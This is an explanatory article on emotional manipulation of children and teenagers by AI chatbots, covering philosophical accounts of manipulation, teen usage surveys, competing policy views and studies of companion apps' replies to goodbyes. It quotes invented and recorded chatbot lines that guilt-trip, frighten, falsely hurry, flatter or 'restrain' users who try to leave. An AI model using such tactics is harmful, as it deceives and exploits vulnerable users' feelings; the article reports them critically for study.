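# Emotional manipulation of young people by AI chatbots: guilt, fear, false urgency and excessive praise

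## What emotional manipulation by a chatbot is

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in everyday language. It uses a large language model, a statistical model that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A chatbot emotionally manipulates a person when its answers influence them by deceiving them or exploiting their feelings or weaknesses, instead of by giving reasons they could weigh. Public concern centres on young people (children and teenagers). JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counted 16 US states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. The laws followed several widely reported cases in which young people died by suicide after conversations with chatbots.

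An invented example shows the main tactics. A 14-year-old has spent the evening with a chatbot, showing it a poem and describing an argument with her friend Maya. At 11:15 on a school night, she tells it she is going to bed.

The program could answer with a guilt appeal, which implies that the user's choice hurts the chatbot or lets it down: "Already? I waited all day for you. I'll just be here by myself, I guess." Or it could use a fear appeal, which stresses a real or invented threat to influence the user's choice: "If you go to sleep now, Maya will have the whole class against you by morning." False urgency is pressure to act or stay now when nothing real depends on the timing, for instance "We have to write your apology in the next ten minutes or it won't work." Excessive praise is stronger than the work or idea deserves, or is given regardless of quality: "That poem is the best thing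 anyone your age has ever written. A mind like yours can't stop now."

A reply that used none of these tactics could still be warm. It might wish her goodnight, say that the poem's second verse is stronger than its ending, and suggest talking to Maya at school. She could check the opinion against the poem and ignore the advice without losing anything.

Real messages mix the tactics. The line about Maya, for example, both frightens and hurries her. But fear and urgency are not suspect in themselves. If she had typed that the carbon monoxide alarm was sounding, the chatbot would be right to reply "get everyone out of the house now", even though that message is frightening and urgent.

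### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate, and coercion as narrowing someone's options until only one is rational. Both are open. A girl knows what is going on whether a parent persuades her by arguing that she will be tired tomorrow or coerces her by taking her phone away. Chatbots seldom have the means to coerce, since the user can close the app, but they can manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws much the same distinction, though it classes manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and calls the reason-giving kind "rational persuasion".

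It is harder to say what makes an influence manipulative. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle imagines a man called Irving who has failed to persuade a woman called Tonya with reasons and turns to other means. Noggle lists ten, including making Tonya feel guilty, heightening something she fears and charming her into wanting to please him. Hurrying her is not on the list, though it would fit. Most theories of what such tactics have in common treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

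Taken strictly, "bypassing reason" would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but nothing that Irving does, because Tonya still deliberates. Defenders of the definition therefore tend to broaden it to hidden influence. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, more cautiously describes manipulation as often covert, but allows that it may also use emotional weak points to get round scrutiny. This caution is wise, given Noggle's main objection to the hidden-influence view, that people usually notice a guilt trip. Susser and colleagues answer that an overt guilt trip is a failed attempt at a covert one, since a target who sees it can take it into account like any other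 influence.

That answer seems too hasty in the case of an adult who recognizes a sulking parent's guilt trip and gives in anyway. It is more plausible for a chatbot, because the 14-year-old can see that the reply presses her to stay, but not whether the wording comes from a character description, an accident of training or a company's wish for longer sessions.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. This account fits the goodnight replies well. The ten-minute deadline is invented, the forecast about Maya has no basis, and the poem is very unlikely to be the best ever written by a teenager. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such systems as human, finds no strong evidence that they have the intentions or agency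 people attribute to them, so there is little reason to feel guilty about leaving one alone. The account fits nagging and emotional blackmail less well, because neither requires anyone to believe anything false.

Those cases fit the pressure account, on which a manipulator makes refusing worse for the person without using force. In an example Noggle takes from a 1986 book on informed consent, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug anyway. Similarly, a teenager who knows that software does not sulk might still find a chatbot's apparent sulking unpleasant enough to keep chatting until it stops.

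Under the definition in the opening paragraph, manipulation involves either exploitation or deception, which is similar to the definition the philosopher Joel Rudinow gave in 1978. Noggle objects that such definitions don't explain why two such different things share a name. He proposes that both work through mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, as when someone keeps typing though she knows she should be asleep. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher whom Noggle discusses, denies that any set of conditions will capture the concept, and holds that cases shade gradually from clear manipulation to clear innocence.

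The dispute matters little for the four invented replies, because each contains or implies something false and so is at least trickery. It matters more for messages with nothing plainly false in them, such as a nightly "I'm here if you want to talk". An appeal to emotion alone does not make a message manipulative. Noggle points out that graphic pictures of what smoking does, or an invitation to imagine being on the receiving end of an action, appeal to feelings but do not seem manipulative.

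### Why it can wrong someone it does not harm

Suppose the girl wants to stay up, but the chatbot makes her feel guilty by saying "I'd be so disappointed if you were tired tomorrow", so she goes to bed, sleeps well and has a better day. Susser and colleagues would still consider this harmful, because they think manipulation damages autonomy, a person's ability to decide for their own reasons and act on the decision, whatever the outcome. They divide autonomy into competence, being able to think a choice through and act on it, and authenticity, being able to endorse one's motives on reflection. The girl went to bed to spare the chatbot's feelings. If she learned that it probably has none, she might be glad she slept but still reject her reason for going to bed.

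Claudia Mills, whom Noggle quotes, thinks manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator regards the other person. The manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason if it works better than a good one.

Sarah Buss disputes the link to autonomy. She argues that people under manipulation still make their own choices, and that much manipulation, in courtship for example, is harmless or even valuable. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at reaching the ends they have chosen, which reduces their autonomy even if they still make their own choices. Noggle adds a harder case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into holding firm. This seems to serve her autonomy overall, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation. The most defensible position is probably that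 manipulation always counts against an act, but that stronger reasons can sometimes outweigh it. Susser and colleagues allow this where a life is in immediate danger, a standard that keeping a teenager in a chat past eleven does not come close to meeting.

Akbulut and colleagues measure both sides of this distinction, approximating "process harm" by how often a model uses manipulative cues and "outcome harm" by how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift. Across nine studies, they recruited 10,101 adults in the US, the UK and India through crowd-work platforms. Some discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read information cards. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful the model was. A chatbot might therefore make many guilt appeals that have little effect, or a few that work, so counting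 suspect messages cannot replace studying their effects. These experiments cannot show whether the same holds for teenagers chatting about their friends.

### Whether a chatbot has to intend it

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional. If a language model has no intentions, their definition seems to imply that no chatbot can manipulate anyone, and that the girl's guilt came from something other than manipulation.

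Few people would be content with that, and it is doubtful that manipulation requires intention even among humans. Noggle reports Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only want to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts, though she never consciously means to. Small children also manipulate people before they can form the elaborate plans that some theories require.

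Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever hold users longest. It could well end up using influences that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, or say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by carelessness, meaning a disregard for whether an influence shows people real reasons. A related option is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

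In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) try to keep intention as part of manipulation without making any claim about a system's inner life. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. One test they cite is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell what a language model foresaw, because its picture of the world is implicit in its internal numbers and nobody can simply read it off. They also insist that designers remain responsible however unpredictable a system becomes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, also traces a system's incentive and intention to its designer, but concedes that this gets complicated once the system acts autonomously.

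Whether a chatbot's message manipulates a young user depends on how it works on them, and the guilt they feel is just as strong when no person wrote the message. Intention still matters for blame, and there the useful questions are what the company's staff wanted, what they could have foreseen, and whether they checked.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a system can learn manipulation that its designers never wanted, one of which is imitation. Models learn from human writing, and people in novels and message threads often plead when someone leaves, so pleading is a likely reply to "I'm going to bed".

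The other route is training on feedback such as approval, clicks or viewing time. Developers adjust the model towards replies that score well, so if flattery scores well, the model becomes more flattering. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the system's reward during training. The model may still not learn the behaviour, because training may be too short or the model too weak to find it. The time horizon also matters. They note that a recommender system cannot addict anyone in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually. By the same logic, scoring single replies mostly rewards what pleases users immediately, while scoring a model on whether users return next month would reward whatever brings them back, including habit.

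Written instructions are a more direct cause. A company, or a user who designs a character, can describe a jealous boyfriend who hates being alone, and the model will play him. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce manipulative behaviour when instructed to. The character's author may have wanted it to use guilt, but a 14-year-old who picked the character from a menu has not necessarily agreed to that.

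A company that earns more when people stay longer has a commercial reason to measure session length, train its models on it and promote the characters that raise it. Companies were discouraging people from logging off before chatbots did. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber's app reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. Researchers have since run experiments on the farewell messages of companion apps. It is seldom possible to tell from a single message what caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. For example, rewriting a character description won't fix a model that learned from its training data to plead with users.

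### Kinds of chatbot, and how many teenagers use them

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed or marketed as friends, partners or characters that have an ongoing relationship with the user. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, serve many tasks. The difference is clear in how they are advertised but much less clear in how people use them. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who uses ChatGPT and Gemini for practice questions, and who also kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" before a chemistry test.

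JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that both can have, such as flattery, humanlike presentation and ways of prolonging a conversation. It also conceded that there is little evidence yet of a general causal link between those features and harm. *A survey of 1,458 US teens*, a Ben's Bites newsletter item, cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 59% of US teenagers said they used ChatGPT and 9% Character.AI. A rule that covered only companion products would miss most of the conversations, which strengthens JCOTS's case. Still, the label gives some indication of what a company is selling, and a product sold as a girlfriend invites attachment from the first message.

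*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of American 13-to-17-year-olds conducted in September and October 2025. In the survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. Looking things up (57%) and schoolwork (54%) were far more common uses than casual conversation (16%) or emotional support and advice (12%).

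Newer surveys have higher numbers, though their questions differ. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, which the advocacy group Common Sense Media published that October. In the survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds had also used it in their free time, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot".

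Estimates of emotional use vary most. OPB also covers a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That is about five times Pew's 12%. A year's growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and JED's category includes much more than asking for support. Levine's *How AI Chatbots Can Affect Teen Mental Health* summarises a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which found that nearly one in five teenagers and young adults turned to chatbots when stressed, angry or sad, up from one in eight a year earlier. According to Levine, 63% of the young people who use these tools tell no one.

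## Three views on what chatbots may do with young users

A teenager who tells a chatbot things she tells nobody else might be getting help, picking up a bad habit, or both. Legislators, campaigners, researchers and companies disagree about how much of this confiding to allow, and most lean towards one of three views.

Suppose the 14-year-old with the poem has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a month, and when she says she is going to bed, it wishes her goodnight and doesn't try to keep her talking. On the first view, nothing is wrong, because chatbots are bad for young people when they use guilt, pressure and flattery, and this reply contains none. On the second view, she still has a pretend friend, and its politeness only makes the pretence more convincing. On the third view, she is probably better off for having had something to talk to about Maya, and a law that targets the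 worst chatbots could take this one away too.

Nobody in the debate defends the reply that sulks. They disagree about what else has to go with it.

### Removing the tactics

JCOTS comes closest to the first view. Virginia's legislators had asked it to study two bills, one of which would have barred minors from companion chatbots capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or holding sexually explicit conversations. In August 2026 JCOTS advised them to try again with a bill aimed at the design of chatbots instead of the content of conversations.

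Under its proposals, companies could not make leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. All users, adults and children, would get a break reminder every two hours and a summary of their use after each session. The standard version of a chatbot would show only limited sycophancy (telling users what pleases them) and would be incapable of romantic or sexual conversation. Minors would start with the most restrictive settings, which their parents could loosen.

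The main argument for this approach is that the same feature can help one user and hurt another. Follow-up questions can teach someone to use a model well, or draw them into very long conversations, in which dependence and delusions become more likely. A warm tone can help a user reflect or confirm a distorted belief. JCOTS thinks that context and incentives matter a lot. A model that clinicians supervise might use warmth well, while a company whose revenue depends on engagement may put engagement ahead of safety. Someone who accepts this argument would let the girl talk about Maya or her loneliness, but would change how the program responds when she tries to stop. A ban on sensitive topics would end the conversation without preventing the program from making her feel guilty for leaving.

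Regulating design also avoids the dispute about developers' intentions. JCOTS holds that a feature can put users at risk whether or not its developer meant to manipulate anyone, so a regulator could judge the product without first establishing intent.

JCOTS justifies acting on thin evidence by pointing to social media, where companies' voluntary promises mostly failed and research came slowly, partly because companies guarded their data. It also cites researchers who argued to the British government that documented harm to individuals has been enough to bring in rules for other unsafe products. It therefore wants a law now, with compulsory incident reports and a review of the results after a year. JCOTS sees the safeguards that companies have already introduced for teenagers as a sign that such rules are technically feasible.

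JCOTS goes further than the first view in one respect, because its standard chatbot would also avoid personal pronouns and language that mimics empathy. The girl's goodnight would therefore be rather flat unless a parent had changed the settings. ARI, a US advocacy group, makes a similar proposal in *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*. An essay in The Fulcrum argues for a default chatbot that would fail the Turing test, so that nobody would mistake it for a person, because an occasional notice saying "this is an AI" can do little when everything else about a chatbot suggests otherwise. A default is still weaker than a prohibition because someone can switch it off, but JCOTS sees this as an advantage, since it counts users' choice and autonomy among its principles.

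JCOTS advises a legislature and sells no products. The people it thanks for information include representatives of a computer and communications trade association and a video game trade association, as well as campaigners from groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction.

### Objecting to the relationship itself

In April 2025 Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group on children and media, rated companion chatbots as a category "Unacceptable" for minors and advised against them for anyone under 18. For its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), testers worked with Stanford's Brainstorm lab, which studies mental health and technology, to assess Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions. The testers easily got round age limits, drew the companions into sexual role-play and received dangerous advice.

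A company could in principle fix all of those faults. James Steyer, the group's founder, also objected that companions are "designed to create emotional attachment and dependency", and that objection would still apply after the fixes. The testers found that companions routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite disclaimers. The group therefore called for scrutiny of emotional dependency as well as the topics companions will discuss.

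Even so, the assessment only partly fits the second view. Nina Vasan, the Stanford lab's director, said, "Until there are stronger safeguards, kids should not be using them. Period." Her condition would allow a companion that has those safeguards. But the group soon widened its warning. In September 2025, Torney (2025), who directs its AI work, told a US Senate committee that Meta AI and other chatbots posed unacceptable risks to children and teenagers.

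The politicians behind New York's 2026 law object more directly to the relationship. From 1 January 2027, the law will, among other things, stop chatbots from claiming human emotions or a personal relationship with a minor, as Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, helped to write it. When Gonzalez introduced the bill, she said that companion chatbots were "endangering our youth" and that delay would leave more children open to exploitation (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*). After it passed, she told City & State (2026) that companies had been free to release ever more powerful systems without meaningful protections, and pointed to dozens of tragic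 cases. Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in late October, said that no company should sell children chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more". She also complained that young people's first relationship is no longer with a human being (Grabien, *‘Save Them from That’*).

Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet for the bill, argues that children become attached to chatbots faster than to people because chatbots mirror their emotions, keep validating them and are always available. This attachment can then displace real relationships. The fact sheet also says that a teenager who starts with schoolwork and moves on to personal matters is more likely to treat the chatbot's replies as a trusted friend's advice than as a machine's output, which gives the chatbot undue influence and makes harm harder to notice.

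That second argument is about manipulation, and it is strong. It fits the trickery account, because a teenager's belief that a chatbot cares about her would be faulty if the chatbot cannot care. A girl who believes it will feel guilty about leaving, and so stay up past eleven, even if the chatbot never appeals to her guilt. NYSUT, New York's teachers' union, makes the same point in *Tell our lawmakers to pass S.9051/A.10379-A*, a letter for supporters to send, which calls chatbots' perceived intimacy "precisely what makes them dangerous".

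*From bans to recalls* (2026), a Brookings policy paper, presents a problem for the first view. It divides the harm from AI companions into three layers. First, companions lack guardrails, so they have encouraged self-harm and sexually exploited minors. Second, companies design them to create dependence through flattery and humanlike presentation. Third, they risk disrupting children's social development. Better guardrails would address the first layer, and JCOTS's design rules would address much of the second. The third could remain, because even a polite, honest, unflattering companion could take up the hours in which a 14-year-old would otherwise have learned to make up with a friend.

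Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her co-authors describe in more detail how that might happen. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* summarises their article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, which two high school students helped to write. One danger is "relational displacement", in which teenagers talk to a chatbot instead of friends, partners or family, and so miss out on practice. The other is "maladaptive relational learning", in which they come to expect from people the instant replies and constant approval they get from software. Susana Ortega, one of the student authors, thinks that a person who always gets full satisfaction has no challenges to learn from.

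Another argument is precautionary. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist, told the same Senate committee that young people must not be the targets of "a sweeping experiment in chatbot deployment". If friendship does shape how a person later handles conflict and closeness, the results would not be clear until the teenagers had grown up.

People who share this view disagree about how far a law should reach. *Model Legislation*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, would keep minors off companion chatbots but would not restrict general-purpose ones. The consumer group Public Citizen has drafted a bill that would keep "human-like AI features" from minors in any generative AI chatbot. Brookings proposes calling such measures "recalls", as with cars and medicines, partly because the word "ban" provokes resistance. In New York, the sponsors' bill prohibits features rather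 than whole chatbots, but a Senate announcement carried the headline *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026).

Several of these people had something to gain. Common Sense Media rates chatbots, campaigns for laws against them and helps to write those laws, and it worked for more than a year to pass the New York bill (Common Sense Media, 2026). Bores was running for Congress when the Assembly passed the bill (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Hochul signed it a week before an election, having made controlling big technology companies a main theme of her campaign, according to Gioino's *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (2026). The bill's less political backers included more than 300 mental health practitioners in New York, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which also campaigned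 for it. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York conference backed the bill but also called chatbots potentially "powerful learning supports" for students when no teacher or parent is available.

### Defending warmth

The third view focuses on teenagers who have few other people to turn to. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) writes that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that cost and stigma keep others from getting care. A chatbot is available at hours when no friend or relative is, and to teenagers whose parents would not know what to say. Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, concedes that the risks are serious and that recent child suicides show a clear need for regulation, but objects to a ban on companion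 chatbots for minors because it would remove the good ones along with the bad and require adults to prove their age.

Ambrose also denies that attachment to a chatbot is bad in itself. Children have long loved characters such as Elmo from *Sesame Street*, and adults love pop stars who don't know them. Psychologists call these one-sided bonds parasocial, and Ambrose cites research suggesting that they give young people a "safe forum" for trying out parts of their personality. The comparison is limited, because a chatbot can remember a child's quarrel with her best friend and ask about it the next day, while Elmo cannot. Ambrose acknowledges that small children may confuse the imaginary with the real, and that nobody yet knows whether chatbots make this worse.

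On this view, talk of addiction repeats earlier alarms about television and video games. Cigarettes harm every child who smokes them because they all contain the same dangerous chemicals, but chatbots differ from one another, and what harms one child may be valuable to another. Ambrose would therefore let parents decide, with controls over time limits, rewards and sycophantic language.

Ambrose is least persuasive on flattery. One of Ambrose's arguments is that people like it, since a study in *Science* found that users preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. Someone who holds the first view would accept that finding but draw the opposite conclusion, because flattery is useful to a manipulator when people like it despite the bad advice. Ambrose's better argument is that "sycophancy" is hard to define. One user might think "please" and "thank you" polite, and another might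 find them ingratiating. CCIA (2026), the trade association for computer and communications companies, made a similar complaint about New York's bill. It argued that a ban on simulating "companionship or an interpersonal relationship" could catch a customer service bot, and that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering young people beneficial AI. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York business lobby, predicted that the bill would effectively ban minors from educational and research tools.

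People who hold the third view need not defend manipulation. Ambrose says that a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in is a bad use of the technology, and that some reward schemes work because children do not realize that someone is manipulating them. JCOTS would agree with both points, but it would make companies remove the pressure, while Ambrose would have them give parents a way to turn it off.

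JCOTS objects that parental controls leave parents to manage different settings on many products. Ambrose, arguing against the collection of children's chat logs, writes that some teenagers ask chatbots about sexuality or health because they feel unsafe raising these subjects at home, and that some parents do not have their children's best interests in mind. The teenagers who most need a chatbot at night may therefore have the parents least likely to adjust its settings well.

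Ha and her colleagues argue on developmental grounds for keeping access, although they also give the best account of harm in support of the second view. They think chatbots can offer guidance to teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counselling. One teenager told them that AI "is cheaper than a therapist". With suitable design, they say, it could help young people reflect and then send them back towards other people. They judge a chatbot by whether it does this or replaces those people. They do not recommend discouraging its use altogether, and they ask schools and policymakers to pay for counselling and relationship education.

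Both camps can quote Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers. In its fact sheet for the New York bill, Common Sense Media mentions that one in three found talking to an AI companion as satisfying as talking to real friends. JCOTS reports from the same research that nearly 40% of those who used companions said they had carried social skills they practised there into their real relationships. Both results are self-reported, and they are compatible. A girl could practise an apology with a chatbot, then make it to a friend, and still enjoy talking to the chatbot more.

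Another argument against a ban is that the technology is improving quickly. *False GUARD*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, cites KORA, a test of how safely models respond to children. A version of ChatGPT from May 2024 scored 37% and one from March 2026 scored 71%. If that continues, a ban would keep children from safer products in order to protect them from ones that no longer exist. But KORA tests conversations that could be inappropriate for minors, and a chatbot might handle those well and still be a poor substitute for a friend.

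Much of the organised support for this view comes from companies with money at stake. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have their own chatbots. Ambrose's argument that sycophancy is uncommon relies on a figure from Anthropic that 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. By contrast, a larger study that Ha leads, on how digital technology affects teenagers' relationships, has funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health.

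### Four questions on which the views part

The first view depends most on whether the tactics change what users do. If a guilt appeal at bedtime rarely keeps anyone talking, a rule about goodbyes would achieve little, and there would be much less practical reason to adopt that view. The second view would be almost unaffected, because its holders think attachment keeps users talking and pleading adds little. Ambrose would have one more reason to leave the matter to parents.

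All three camps assume that young people are easier to influence, but they disagree about whom the rules should cover. Common Sense Media and New York's legislators set the limit at 18. Ambrose says that the ability to understand long-term consequences is generally not fully developed until about 15 or 16, which might mean that a 17-year-old needs little more protection than an adult. JCOTS considers age an imperfect guide and would apply several of its rules to all users. If teenagers could resist guilt appeals as well as adults can, rules for minors alone would be hard to justify, but the case for JCOTS's rules for all users would remain.

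It is also unclear whether lasting harm follows. After a year of evening chats, the girl might have fewer friends, might be more confident with the ones she has, or might be much the same. The second view depends most on the answer, because its supporters expect damage from ordinary, well-behaved use as well as from the rare disasters that reach the courts. The camps also disagree about what to do before anyone knows. JCOTS and Prinstein think it reckless to wait for proof while millions of children use the products. Ambrose fears that legislators who act without enough data will destroy benefits they have not yet measured.

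The last question is whether a rule can separate warmth from pressure. "I'm here if you want to talk" is kind when a chatbot says it once to an upset teenager, but much less kind when it says it every night as she tries to leave. The first view needs a rule that distinguishes the two clearly enough for companies to follow and courts to apply. New York's approach depends less on this distinction because the law forbids chatbots to claim feelings or friendship at all, though someone must still decide which sentences do so. If no one can write a clear enough rule, legislators will have to choose between a prohibition that also removes some comfort and reliance on parents, which would let some manipulation through.

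## Guilt and false urgency when a user tries to leave

The best experiments so far on whether guilt appeals keep users talking were done with adults. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, recorded how six companion apps replied to users who said they were leaving, then tested the same kinds of reply on volunteers. Every manipulative reply they tested kept people in the chat longer than a plain goodbye did. The most effective one, which worked by making people curious rather than guilty, added less than a minute and a half on average.

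### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Users can leave a chatbot by closing the app, so they don't need to say goodbye. To find out how often they do, the researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell phrases, including abbreviations such as "gtg". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the search covered whole conversations and a long one has more chances to contain a phrase like "goodbye". The researchers had no such data for Replika, Character.AI or the other big companion apps.

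A goodbye is useful information for an app that profits from longer sessions. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, described it as "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave".

For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app, starting afresh each time. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies by hand. The abstract describes the result as "1,200 real farewells", although the user was simulated in every conversation.

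PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. With 200 attempts per app, chance could shift the higher rates by about seven percentage points either way. If Flourish's true rate were 1%, a test of this size would still find no manipulative replies about one time in seven.

The reported average of 37.4% covers the first five apps. It excludes Flourish, which the authors included as a contrast because it is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health. With Flourish, the average is 31.2%. The 43% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier draft and does not match the counts. De Freitas presented a newer version of the work in 2026, and its abstract, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives the figure as "over one-third".

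The authors sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The counts below are calculated from the authors' percentages. They add up to more than the 374 manipulative replies because some replies used two tactics.

| Tactic | Example or description | Replies, out of 1,000 goodbyes on five apps |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect (a guilt appeal) | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
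| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Fear-of-missing-out hook | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 12 |

Some of these labels are debatable. Hosts often say "You're leaving already?" and mean it kindly, and a friend might ask where someone is going. Premature exit and pressure to respond make up half of all the labels, so a more lenient coder would have reported much lower rates. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but both had co-written the study and knew what it predicted.

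Several of the six tactics create false urgency, though none is called that. A hook suggests that the chance to hear something is about to pass, although the chatbot could just as well produce it tomorrow. A question that demands an answer makes leaving now seem rude. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 position paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, gives an example closer to the 14-year-old's bedtime. A user told a romantic companion chatbot that they had a 9 o'clock curfew and were afraid of getting into trouble, and it replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." The paper draws on real users' chats and on a researcher's test conversations with Character.AI, and does not specify which of these the exchange came from.

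They also describe a milder habit in general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude often praise a question, answer it and then offer more, such as other ways to cook potatoes. This resembles the hook, except that the user knows what is being offered and can judge whether it is worth staying for.

De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish shows that a company's aims shape how its app behaves. That is plausible, but it rests on one app, and the rates for the other five do not closely follow their business models. Chai carries advertising, as PolyBuzz and Talkie do, yet its rate was less than a quarter of theirs. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the differences may partly reflect which characters the apps promote. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions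 or something nobody planned.

### The experiment with 1,161 adults

In May 2025 the researchers paid 1,161 American adults (average age 42) to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. After a pop-up marked the end of the required time, each participant chose and sent one of three ready-made farewells, such as "I'm going to head off now".

Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies. One was a plain goodbye, and the other five were manipulative replies from the audit, one for each tactic except ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then press a prominent "End Conversation" button or continue for up to ten more minutes. They did not know in advance that they would earn 17 cents for each extra minute, so the money was not a reason to stay.

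| Jessie's reply | Further messages from the user | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
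| Guilt appeal ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies scored higher than the plain goodbye on all three measures, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The paper's best-known claim, that such replies raise engagement "by up to 14×", comes from the hook. People who received it sent an average of 3.60 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. That is 15.7 times as many, or 14.7 times *more*, which seems to have been rounded down to 14. The same calculation gives the paper's other multiples, five times longer and six times more words.

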